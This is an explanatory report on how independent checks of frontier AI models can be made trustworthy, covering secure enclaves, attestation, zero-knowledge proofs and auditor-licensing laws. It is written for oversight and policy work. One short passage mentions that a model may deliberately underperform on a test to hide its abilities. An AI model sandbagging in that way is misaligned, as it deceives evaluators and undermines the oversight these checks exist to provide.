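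An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire. In this pilot, the cloud provider was Google, whose model was being tested. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's report about its software. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary and would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of the code.

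The pilot therefore protected the questions well against a careless employee copying them into training data, but much less well against a determined effort by Google itself. *Double Blind Evals* discloses all of these gaps, though half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* thanks Google, among others, for early funding and support of PySyft, the software that managed the exchange.

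Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing NVIDIA's 2023 measurements. Legal agreements and code review are a bigger obstacle. Model size is also an obstacle. This model fitted on one NVIDIA chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13. NVIDIA says its newer Blackwell systems can protect up to eight chips together and run models at up to 98% of their normal speed.

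### Remote attestation and the chip maker's key

The signed hash in step 3 is an example of remote attestation. The manufacturer burns a secret into each chip, and the chip uses that secret to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key.

A checker compares the hash and confirms that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate. It also sends the enclave a fresh random number to include in the report, so nobody can reuse an old report.

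Attestation depends on the chip manufacturer's keys. Anyone who stole the right key could sign a convincing report about software that had never run. Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks. NVIDIA also runs services that verify reports from its own chips, so anyone who uses them depends on NVIDIA for both the report and the check. Browsers could drop the certificate authority DigiNotar within days because websites had others to choose from. A regulator could hardly drop a maker of advanced AI chips in the same way, because there are very few of them.

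In 2025, researchers broke the protections on secure hardware from several major makers. According to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel replied that its product was never meant to resist this kind of physical attack. AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix, according to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025).

That answer may satisfy a bank that rents a server from a cloud company with no interest in its data, but in an AI evaluation the developer may own the building that houses the server. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, which is more than Intel or AMD now promises. An evaluator could insist on a neutral data centre with guards and cameras, but would then have to trust whoever runs it.

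### Tying the result to the model that customers use

A confidential test does not show that customers later get the same model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that lets customers check this. An enclave tests the model and publishes a signed record containing the result and hashes of the model and the test. Customers use the model through another enclave, which refuses to start if the model's hash differs from the one in the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the question, the model and the test result, and a dissatisfied customer could take that statement to a regulator.

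The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors. Producing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text, typically shorter than a word) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar hardware without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as normal use on a GPU, mostly because it had no GPU itself. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with a suitable GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use, and Google's pilot suggests that the difference could be much smaller.

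They also compressed the model to save memory. Their design can prove that a compressed copy came from a particular original, and they suggest that a developer could test the copy and sell the original. But the proof covers only where the copy came from. Compression can change how a model behaves, so the original might fail a test that the copy passes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output

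A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model, and it does not depend on a chip maker's key. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a hash and prevents the provider from changing them later. The provider then attaches a proof to an answer, and anyone can check the proof with ordinary software.

Checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. If each table has 4,096 rows and columns, repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about 69 billion steps. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times r. That takes about 50 million steps, and if C is wrong, the two answers almost certainly differ. Running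 a language model consists largely of such multiplications. Proof systems apply related random checks to every layer, and zero-knowledge versions also mask the numbers so the checker learns nothing about the weights.

Two systems show how far these proofs had come by November 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one and compares it with the other, Anthropic's FlashProve. The table also includes an older system, zkLLM, with measurements from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

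| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | By default, the next token after a 1,024-token text | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Yes |

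These times depend heavily on the hardware and on what the researchers count. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured zkLLM at 48 seconds for 2,048 tokens on a model of the same size, excluding one-time preparation. Another system, DeepProve, took 21 minutes for 1,024 tokens on a model with only 270 million parameters.

A Sable proof costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but Song reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as processing the same text normally.

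Proving every answer would be too expensive, but random checks could be enough. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of a million answers. If a regulator picks 500 answers at random and demands proofs, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If each proof costs 50 times as much as a normal answer, the 500 proofs would add 2.5% to the provider's computing bill. The provider would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones the regulator had picked.

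Exactness is harder to achieve because AI chips round numbers in ways that can vary with the hardware and the order of the calculations. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove the computations of an integer version of the model instead. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For the proof to cover what customers get, a provider would have to serve them the integer version, and an evaluator would have to test that version too.

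Song's own system checks the model as it runs, with its normal rounding, by sampling parts of the calculation after the answer is finished. Sampling saves resources, but the default limit lets a provider skip just under half of the work. A provider that skipped half would have a 0.5¹⁰⁵ chance of passing 105 random checks, which is tiny even over many attempts. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 checks in each of three groups and about 6.6 times the resources per proof. Song has so far produced full proofs only for small models.

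A relying party still has to trust the mathematical assumptions and the checking software, though others can inspect or rewrite the software. It also needs to know that the committed weights belong to the model that the evaluator tested. Anyone can confirm this for a public model. For a closed model, an enclave could compute the commitment during the test, but the relying party would then have to trust the chip maker again.

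### Rebuilding software and publishing it

A signed hash of an enclave's software is useful only if somebody knows what that software does. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. Most relying parties will never try this, but a single honest person who rebuilds the software and gets a different hash can expose a substitution to everyone.

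Google's pilot did not fully achieve this. The source code of the enclave's operating system was public, but outsiders could not reproduce individual builds because the process used Google's private signing keys. The lowest layer of a chip's software usually has no public source code. Trask and colleagues point out that this layer is the same for every user of the hardware, which makes it hard to aim a harmful change at one victim.

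Apple has used a related method since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple records every production version of the server software in a public append-only log, like the logs for web certificates, and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running a logged version can read it. To send one person's requests to a server running spying software, Apple would have to put that software in the log, where a researcher might find it.

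Each user's device receives the proof, which covers the privacy of the request, not the safety of the model's answers. Apple publishes source code for only some of the components, so researchers mostly study compiled programs and cannot rebuild everything. Much of the checking also depends on trusting Apple, which designs the chips, runs the log and writes the software that does the checking on the device. Apple says an outside observer monitors its checks of the server hardware. Apple designed its own servers for the service, so a smaller AI company would need expensive engineering if a government wanted the same protection from it.

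### Nikon's camera certificates

Signed evidence has had a small public test in photography. Some cameras sign each picture so that viewers can check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. Nikon added this feature to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within weeks a user showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on an image that should not have had one. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked the certificates it had issued.

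The signature correctly showed that a Nikon camera had signed the file, but the camera's software had not made sure that the picture showed a real scene, which is what viewers wanted to know. Nobody had to steal a key or break the cryptography. An enclave could fail the same way if its approved code had a fault that both sides missed.

The revocation also invalidated the credentials on honest photographers' pictures. Nikon could accept this because the service was new and few people depended on it. People found the fault quickly partly because anyone could buy the camera and experiment with it, whereas few people can experiment with an enclave that holds a leading AI model.

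### Inspection equipment that neither side controls

Arms-control negotiators faced this problem decades before AI developers did. An inspector may need to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but its owner cannot reveal the design. They need a device that measures the object and shows only yes or no. The owner fears that the device will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show yes.

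The two sides can build the device together from simple parts that both can examine, as Britain and Norway did in a project that began in 2007. They can also rely on random choice. Suppose the owner supplies ten seemingly identical devices, one of them rigged, and the inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine apart. If taking a device apart would reveal tampering, the inspector has a 10% chance of using the rigged device and a 90% chance of finding it. Under the same assumption, if the owner rigs two or more, the inspector is certain to find at least one.

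In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. If a real warhead would add 3,000 counts to a radiation detector, the owner secretly loads each of two detectors with 7,000 counts beforehand. The inspector sees a total of 10,000 and learns nothing about the 3,000. A fake that added only 2,000 would give 9,000. The owner could hide the difference by loading 8,000 into one detector, but the inspector randomly decides which detector to use on the object under inspection and which to use on a warhead known to be real, so the owner gets caught half the time. After ten rounds, the chance of escaping is about one in 1,000.

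Researchers have adapted these ideas to agreements on AI. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save snapshots of the weights they are training. Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the training the developer had declared. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify an international agreement, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Some of the technology does not exist yet. Another proposal would use an openly available language model as the inspector, running in an enclave with instructions both sides had approved. It could read a company's private records and report only the answers to agreed questions.

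Taking equipment apart works less well for AI chips than for radiation detectors. NVIDIA's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and few laboratories could tell whether someone had changed a handful of them. Separate monitoring devices made from simpler, older chips are therefore more promising for rival governments than security features inside the AI chips. But a monitor outside the chip can detect less of the chip's activity, and inspectors still have to find all the data centres.

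### Requiring two of three checkers to agree

A regulator can also reduce its dependence on one vendor by using several. Suppose three checkers each wrongly pass an unsafe model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the regulator requires at least two passes, the chance of a false pass is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If each checker also wrongly fails 10% of safe models, the regulator blocks only 2.8% of safe models. If the regulator has to suspend one checker, the system still works as long as the other two are required to agree.

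Now suppose that all three checkers use the same software library, and that it causes half of each checker's false passes. The library then causes all three to pass the same 5% of unsafe models. Each checker independently passes about 5.3% of the remaining unsafe models, and at least two checkers pass the same one about 0.8% of the time. The overall rate of false passes is about 5.8%, roughly twice as high as before, even though each checker is just as accurate. Adding more checkers that use this library could not bring the rate below 5%.

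A regulator may not notice what the checkers share. Three firms could rent enclaves from three cloud companies and still all use NVIDIA chips and PySyft. The regulator would need a list of each checker's chips, software, test questions and main suppliers before it could treat their results as independent.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that running a test on several makers' hardware makes a result harder to forge, but also means that one broken enclave is enough to leak the model or the questions. If each of three makers' products has an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance that an attacker could forge two results is 0.7%, while the chance that at least one enclave exposes the secrets is 14%. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this trade-off because any number of checkers can examine the same proof without receiving the model. Those checkers should still use verification programs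 written by different people.

### What a valid proof cannot establish

Brundage and colleagues recommended secure hardware for AI chips in 2020, but added that "not all important claims admit verification". One such claim is that an evaluator chose the right test. Suppose a regulator is 95% sure that an evaluator ran a test correctly, and experts think the test has a 60% chance of exposing a dangerous ability if the model has it. The chance of finding the ability is then 57%. Proof that the test ran correctly would raise that chance only to 60%, while a test that caught 90% of such abilities would raise it to about 86% without any new proof.

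A proof also cannot stop a developer from choosing which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best. An enclave could have certified all of their scores as genuine. If 27 equally good versions had scores with a random error of about 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

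A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, a risk that Schnabl and colleagues mention as a reason for better audits. Attestation would accurately record the poor performance. An evaluator would need other methods, such as retraining the model or studying its internal workings, to find out what it can do, and the enclave would have to allow those methods.

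## What current laws and agreements require of AI verifiers

Unlike technical proofs, laws can make a developer open its records and can punish an evaluator for choosing a weak test. But most of the rules for AI verifiers are new, and many are voluntary or have not taken effect.

### What is in force

The most detailed American text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still a bill. It would make the largest AI developers hire independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed by the Department of Commerce. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The last entry in LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is its referral to two House committees that day. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026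 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the SB 813 framework as voluntary. Older accounts of SB 813 are unreliable. Some say it failed, and others describe an early version that would have protected certified developers in court. A June 2026 version would have set up a state commission, but legislators later dropped that provision.

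Of the three states covered in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, only Illinois requires audits. Its SB 315 makes frontier developers get an independent audit every year and sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication. Virginia ordered a study of how to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), which could lead to a bill in early 2027. Connecticut chose a pilot. If the state assigned verifiers to some companies, let others choose, and paid for back-checks on both groups, a pilot could show whether assignment itself makes a difference, which the Gujarat trial left open.

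| Text | Status | Does anyone have to get a check? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, sent to House committees in July 2026 | The largest developers, if it passes |
| California SB 813 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed | Frontier developers, every year |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted; orders a study | No |
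| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | No, it is voluntary |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Makers of some high-risk systems |

Leading AI executives and President Trump signed the White House accord on the safety of frontier models. Lau and colleagues count it among that month's voluntary measures. Regulators cannot revoke a licence or impose a fine under a voluntary accord, so any checks last only as long as the companies cooperate.

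In the European Union, a notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products before they go on sale. Under the EU's AI Act, companies can certify most high-risk systems themselves, without a notified body, including software that sorts job applicants. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, though a company that fully follows the EU's technical standards may choose to check these itself too. AI inside products that already need a safety certificate goes through the certification procedures for those products.

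The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Five questions about each verifier

| | FRONTIER Act: licensed IVO | California: registered auditor | EU: notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | The developer, from the licensed IVOs | The company that wants an audit | The maker, except for some systems that public authorities use |
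| Who pays? | Probably the developer; regulations could set terms | Normally the same company | The maker |
| Who sees the full report? | The developer and the government | The company | The maker, and the designating authority on request |
| Who can repeat the check? | An IVO, if the government orders it | Nobody has a stated right to, but the state can investigate the auditor | National market authorities |
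| What does the verifier lose if it is wrong? | Its licence; damages only in extreme cases | Its registration, if it broke the rules | Its designation; damages where national law allows |

In all three systems, the company being examined chooses its verifier. The laws rely on government to correct for this afterwards by licensing verifiers, reading their reports and removing bad ones.

The EU already has a different arrangement for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which notified bodies do not certify. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. These experts do not depend on the developer's goodwill for access or future assignments. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026, but it uses them when it suspects a problem or lacks information, so they do not guarantee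 regular checks.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only "very large" developers need an IVO, meaning those that, over three years, had more than $5 billion of revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Developers with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending need a simpler annual audit, in which an unlicensed third party checks whether they follow their own published safety rules. An IVO must also judge whether a developer's rules are good enough.

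The process has these steps:

1. An organisation applies to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. It submits a plan that covers its tests, methods, staff and subcontractors.
2. The Under Secretary licenses it after finding that the plan is adequate and that the organisation is independent of the AI industry.
3. A very large developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it the unredacted records, staff and systems that it reasonably needs.
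4. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.
6. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer sends the government its response and publishes a redacted copy.

If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to say so in a further report. If it concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

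If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first regular report might not arrive until March 2029. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO with room for a client got its licence three months after that, at the end of September 2027, developers would then have a year to hire one.

### Conflict-of-interest rules that regulators have yet to write

The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires independence from the whole AI industry, while AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, forbids control by the company under evaluation. On a strict reading, the bill would exclude an evaluator such as Goodfire if a competitor of its client still owned part of it.

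But the Under Secretary would decide what independence means. The bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest and requires IVOs to report their sources of funding. It does not settle whether free computing credits, a donor's shares in an AI company or a job at a developer last year would disqualify anyone. These are the conflicts AI evaluators have now, so a weak regulation could change very little.

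Under the bill's rules for the simpler yearly audit, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The section on IVOs includes neither rule, although IVOs have the more important job. The Under Secretary could add both rules by regulation.

Neither rule would be enough. New York's garages charge a fixed fee but still compete for drivers by being lenient. The bill does not require developers to change IVOs every few years, and adding that requirement would not be enough either, since false reports were common in Gujarat even with such a limit.

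### The choice of IVO and the threat to revoke its licence

Because so few developers would count as very large, each one would matter a great deal to its IVO. Suppose an IVO has two equally valuable clients. If a harsh report is certain to make one of them leave, it costs the IVO half of its income. A lenient report risks the IVO's licence, and therefore all of its income. An IVO that cares only about money will write the lenient report unless doing so carries a more than 50% chance of losing its licence. If a harsh report has only a 20% chance of making the client leave, that threshold falls to 10%.

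Better detection is therefore only one way to keep an IVO honest. The government could also make it harder for a developer to leave its IVO, for instance by requiring the Under Secretary's consent to the change. If the government assigned the IVO, as the Gujarat reform did with auditors, the developer could no longer threaten to leave.

The bill contains a strong penalty for leniency. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have lacked acceptable protection against catastrophe. This penalty resembles Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentive and has the same weakness, because it deters nobody unless the government finds most of the models that were wrongly verified.

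An IVO can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This is fair and rewards IVOs for reporting problems in writing. It also encourages them to protect themselves with long lists of warnings, in which a reader may miss the serious one.

The government would also have to decide what counts as a miss. Under the bill, protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits that could cause a $1 trillion disaster would pass if the chance of that disaster were below 5%. One honest IVO might estimate the chance at 1% and another at 10%, and no measurement available today could show which was right. Without a numerical limit like those in Gujarat, the Under Secretary could rarely be sure that an IVO was wrong, and a revocation based on a disputed estimate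 would be hard to defend in court.

### Reports that reach the government and the developer together

This clause would prevent a developer from suppressing a harsh report, because the Under Secretary would already have a copy. It would also make opinion shopping harder, because a developer that hired three licensed IVOs could not hide the two worst results once the IVOs had reported them. The developer might still dismiss an IVO that was about to report a bad result.

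The clause would not have covered Promontory, which softened its reports while they were still drafts. The FRONTIER Act does not stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft first, but it requires both to keep the material supporting each report for five years and to show it to the government on request. If "supporting materials" includes earlier drafts, an investigator could compare them. A short regulation could settle this by requiring IVOs to record every change a client suggests, as Promontory later agreed to do.

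In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but wants records made at the time of the events and truly independent verification. Ciber's undocumented tests of voting machines show why such records are needed.

### An order to repeat the work

The Under Secretary could order an assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Of the provisions in these texts, this is the closest to Gujarat's back-checks, and the evidence supports including it. But the bill leaves these assessments to the government's discretion, while Gujarat's back-checks were routine and random. If officials order a repeat only when they are suspicious, they will miss faulty reports that look fine.

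The clause also does not require a different IVO to do the repeat assessment. The Under Secretary may tell the developer to get another assessment or tell a licensed IVO to prepare one. If the original IVO repeats its own test, it will probably repeat its mistakes. If the developer picks the second IVO, that IVO may also want the developer's future business.

A programme of random repeat assessments would be small enough to run. If five very large developers each sent the government two reports a year, repeating 20% of the assessments would add two a year. An IVO with two clients would write four reports a year and have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of having at least one of its assessments repeated. Over two years, the chance would be 83%. The government would need to choose the second IVO and pay it from a fund that developers could not withhold.

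### Immunity from lawsuits

Under the bill, victims of an AI catastrophe could almost never sue the IVO that had approved the model. There is an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, using the definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and they could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the court had dealt with any early request to dismiss the case.

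This last rule greatly weakens the exception. Proof that a verifier acted deliberately is usually in its own emails and drafts, as it was with Promontory. Damage to property never qualifies for the exception, so if an IVO knowingly approved a dangerous model that then caused a cyberattack costing $1 billion but injuring nobody, the victims could not recover anything from the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting facts, but the same section sets fines only for developers.

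There is a reasonable argument for giving IVOs some protection from liability. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. An IVO with $20 million of assets could pay at most 2% of a $1 billion claim. Insurers might refuse to cover such a firm, and capable people might decide not to start one. Damages above $20 million would not deter the firm further, because it cannot lose more than its assets.

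That argument supports a limit on damages better than it supports immunity. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs risk almost nothing except their licence. Capping damages at, say, $10 million and requiring insurance would give them a financial stake and give insurers a reason to examine their work. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on their liability. Weil's insurance proposal relies on the same kind of financial stake.

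### What the public can see

The government's copies of IVO reports and supporting material would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public would get the version the developer publishes, which may leave out trade secrets, security details and several other kinds of information. The developer must describe and justify its redactions. Federal and state law officers can ask the Under Secretary to review any that seem too broad.

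These safeguards are better than METR's usual terms because the regulator can read material withheld from the public. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive reports, which would put copies outside the federal government. But like the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, the bill limits only the reasons for redaction, not how much can be redacted.

Outsiders with access to the evidence warned about both Symantec and Delve. Under the FRONTIER Act, only officials could compare full reports from different IVOs, so the scheme depends heavily on those officials having the time and skill to do so.

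The exemption applies to what developers and IVOs give the government, but arguably not to the government's own assessment of an IVO. The Under Secretary could therefore publish any serious doubt about an IVO immediately, which the Election Assistance Commission failed to do with Ciber.

### A yearly study of the market

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report to Congress every year on the market for IVOs, including how many there are, whether they could meet demand, how independent they are from the AI industry, and what barriers new firms face. GAO did similar work when it examined the consultants in the Independent Foreclosure Review.

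A study could show Congress that there are too few competing IVOs, although it cannot create more. The shortage matters because the Under Secretary will hesitate to revoke a licence if the only other IVO has no spare staff. The first study would come too early to show much. It is due one year after the bill becomes law, which in the timetable above is nine months before any developer has to hire an IVO.

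### California's register

From 2029, anyone in California who sells or conducts the kinds of AI audit that AB 1405 covers must be registered. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must give the state information about themselves for publication, pay a yearly fee and show their registration number in advertisements. They must also give each client a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the law.

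Registration does not show that an auditor is competent, but under SB 813 the state is to set requirements for IVOs' expertise, methods and independence. The registration requirement starts in 2029, two years after SB 813, so until then California will have a framework for recognising good verifiers but no compulsory register of other auditors.

AB 1405 forbids auditors to seek, negotiate or accept a job with a client while they are working on its audit. Under such a rule, the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the team. A ban suits this case better than disclosure, which leaves readers to guess how the talks affected the evaluation. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. The final summary does not include this cooling-off period, so an auditor could still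 go easy on a client in the hope of a job offer soon after the audit.

Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general. But under New York City's hiring law, the regulator waited for complaints and learned little. A client that passes a lenient audit will not complain, and few other people see the report. Whistleblowers are therefore a more promising source than clients, but the agency would learn more if it also examined a random sample of audits.

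Licensed accountants and accounting firms are exempt from some of the rules, including some on independence, if they meet certain conditions. Their own state board would then investigate complaints about them. The exemption spares them from following two similar sets of rules, and the accounting profession has much more experience with discipline than the new register does. But an accounting licence doesn't guarantee independence, as PwC's work for the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi showed.

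### Notified bodies and the breast implant scandal

Europe has used notified bodies for decades, and one of their worst failures involved breast implants made by the French company PIP. PIP filled the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never ordered a test of the implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to make surprise visits or test medical devices, and that patients' right to damages depended on national law.

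The EU has made surprise audits compulsory for makers of riskier medical devices. The AI Act requires notified bodies to audit companies periodically but does not say that the visits must be unannounced. Its rules on testing are stronger. If a notified body doubts a company's tests, it must run its own, and it can get access to the model itself if other evidence is not enough.

The AI Act also protects against opinion shopping better than the other texts do. A company must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and a notified body must tell the others when it refuses a certificate. A company could still ask informally which body would be easiest. Notified bodies must also be independent of the company's competitors, whereas AEF-1 only requires evaluators to disclose ties to competitors.

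### Who supports licensing, and on what terms

Fathom, which has promoted the idea of IVOs, sponsored SB 813. The bill's other supporters included AI safety groups, while technology trade associations opposed it, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on several of the state laws, argues that auditors have their reputation at stake, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. Such a collapse is unusual. Moody's and S&P survived the inflated ratings of 2008, and Deloitte and PwC survived their settlements in New York.

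People who want audits have mixed opinions of the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the non-profit AVERI, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. This is a serious gap because insiders and leaks exposed many of the failures in other industries.

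The group also criticises the bill for overriding state safeguards. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the bill would bar states from passing new laws on third-party audits of frontier developers. If so, a future Virginia licensing law would be at risk. One national system would save developers from conflicting audits, but it would end the states' experiments before anyone knew which worked.

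The post's main criticism is that the bill gives too little detail about the office that would license IVOs. The rest of the scheme depends on that office, which would have to judge applicants' methods, spot weak reports, order work redone and defend license revocations in court. A poorly staffed office would confirm Weil's objection to IVOs.

Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that California's laws were a small step in the right direction and that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. Gujarat's limits provided such a set, but the FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks does not.

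In 2024, Anthropic expected some form of outside testing to become law but wanted to experiment first. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could speed up the other three. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's proposed framework would give evaluators the unredacted risk report and let them publish their disagreements with it, including any objection to redactions. Evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer. They could say more under this proposal, but the developer would still choose them, which is their main reason to hold back.

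OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement, though it said in a blog post reported by CIO Dive that California could help set the rules for a national system. Its federal blueprint includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) responds that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist. If a law requires audits before anyone knows how to do them well, the first auditors will largely decide what the requirement means, as they did in New York City.

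Schellman and A-LIGN, two auditing firms, want rules for auditors. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN has argued that accreditors keep paid auditors honest. Both firms would profit from compulsory audits, and strict entry rules would also protect them from cheaper competitors. But they also have a legitimate reason to want rules, because honest auditors lose business to lenient ones when nobody enforces standards. Legislators can tell the two motives apart by asking such firms about rules that would cost them money, such as random re-audits of their work, having the regulator assign auditors to clients, and liability for negligence.
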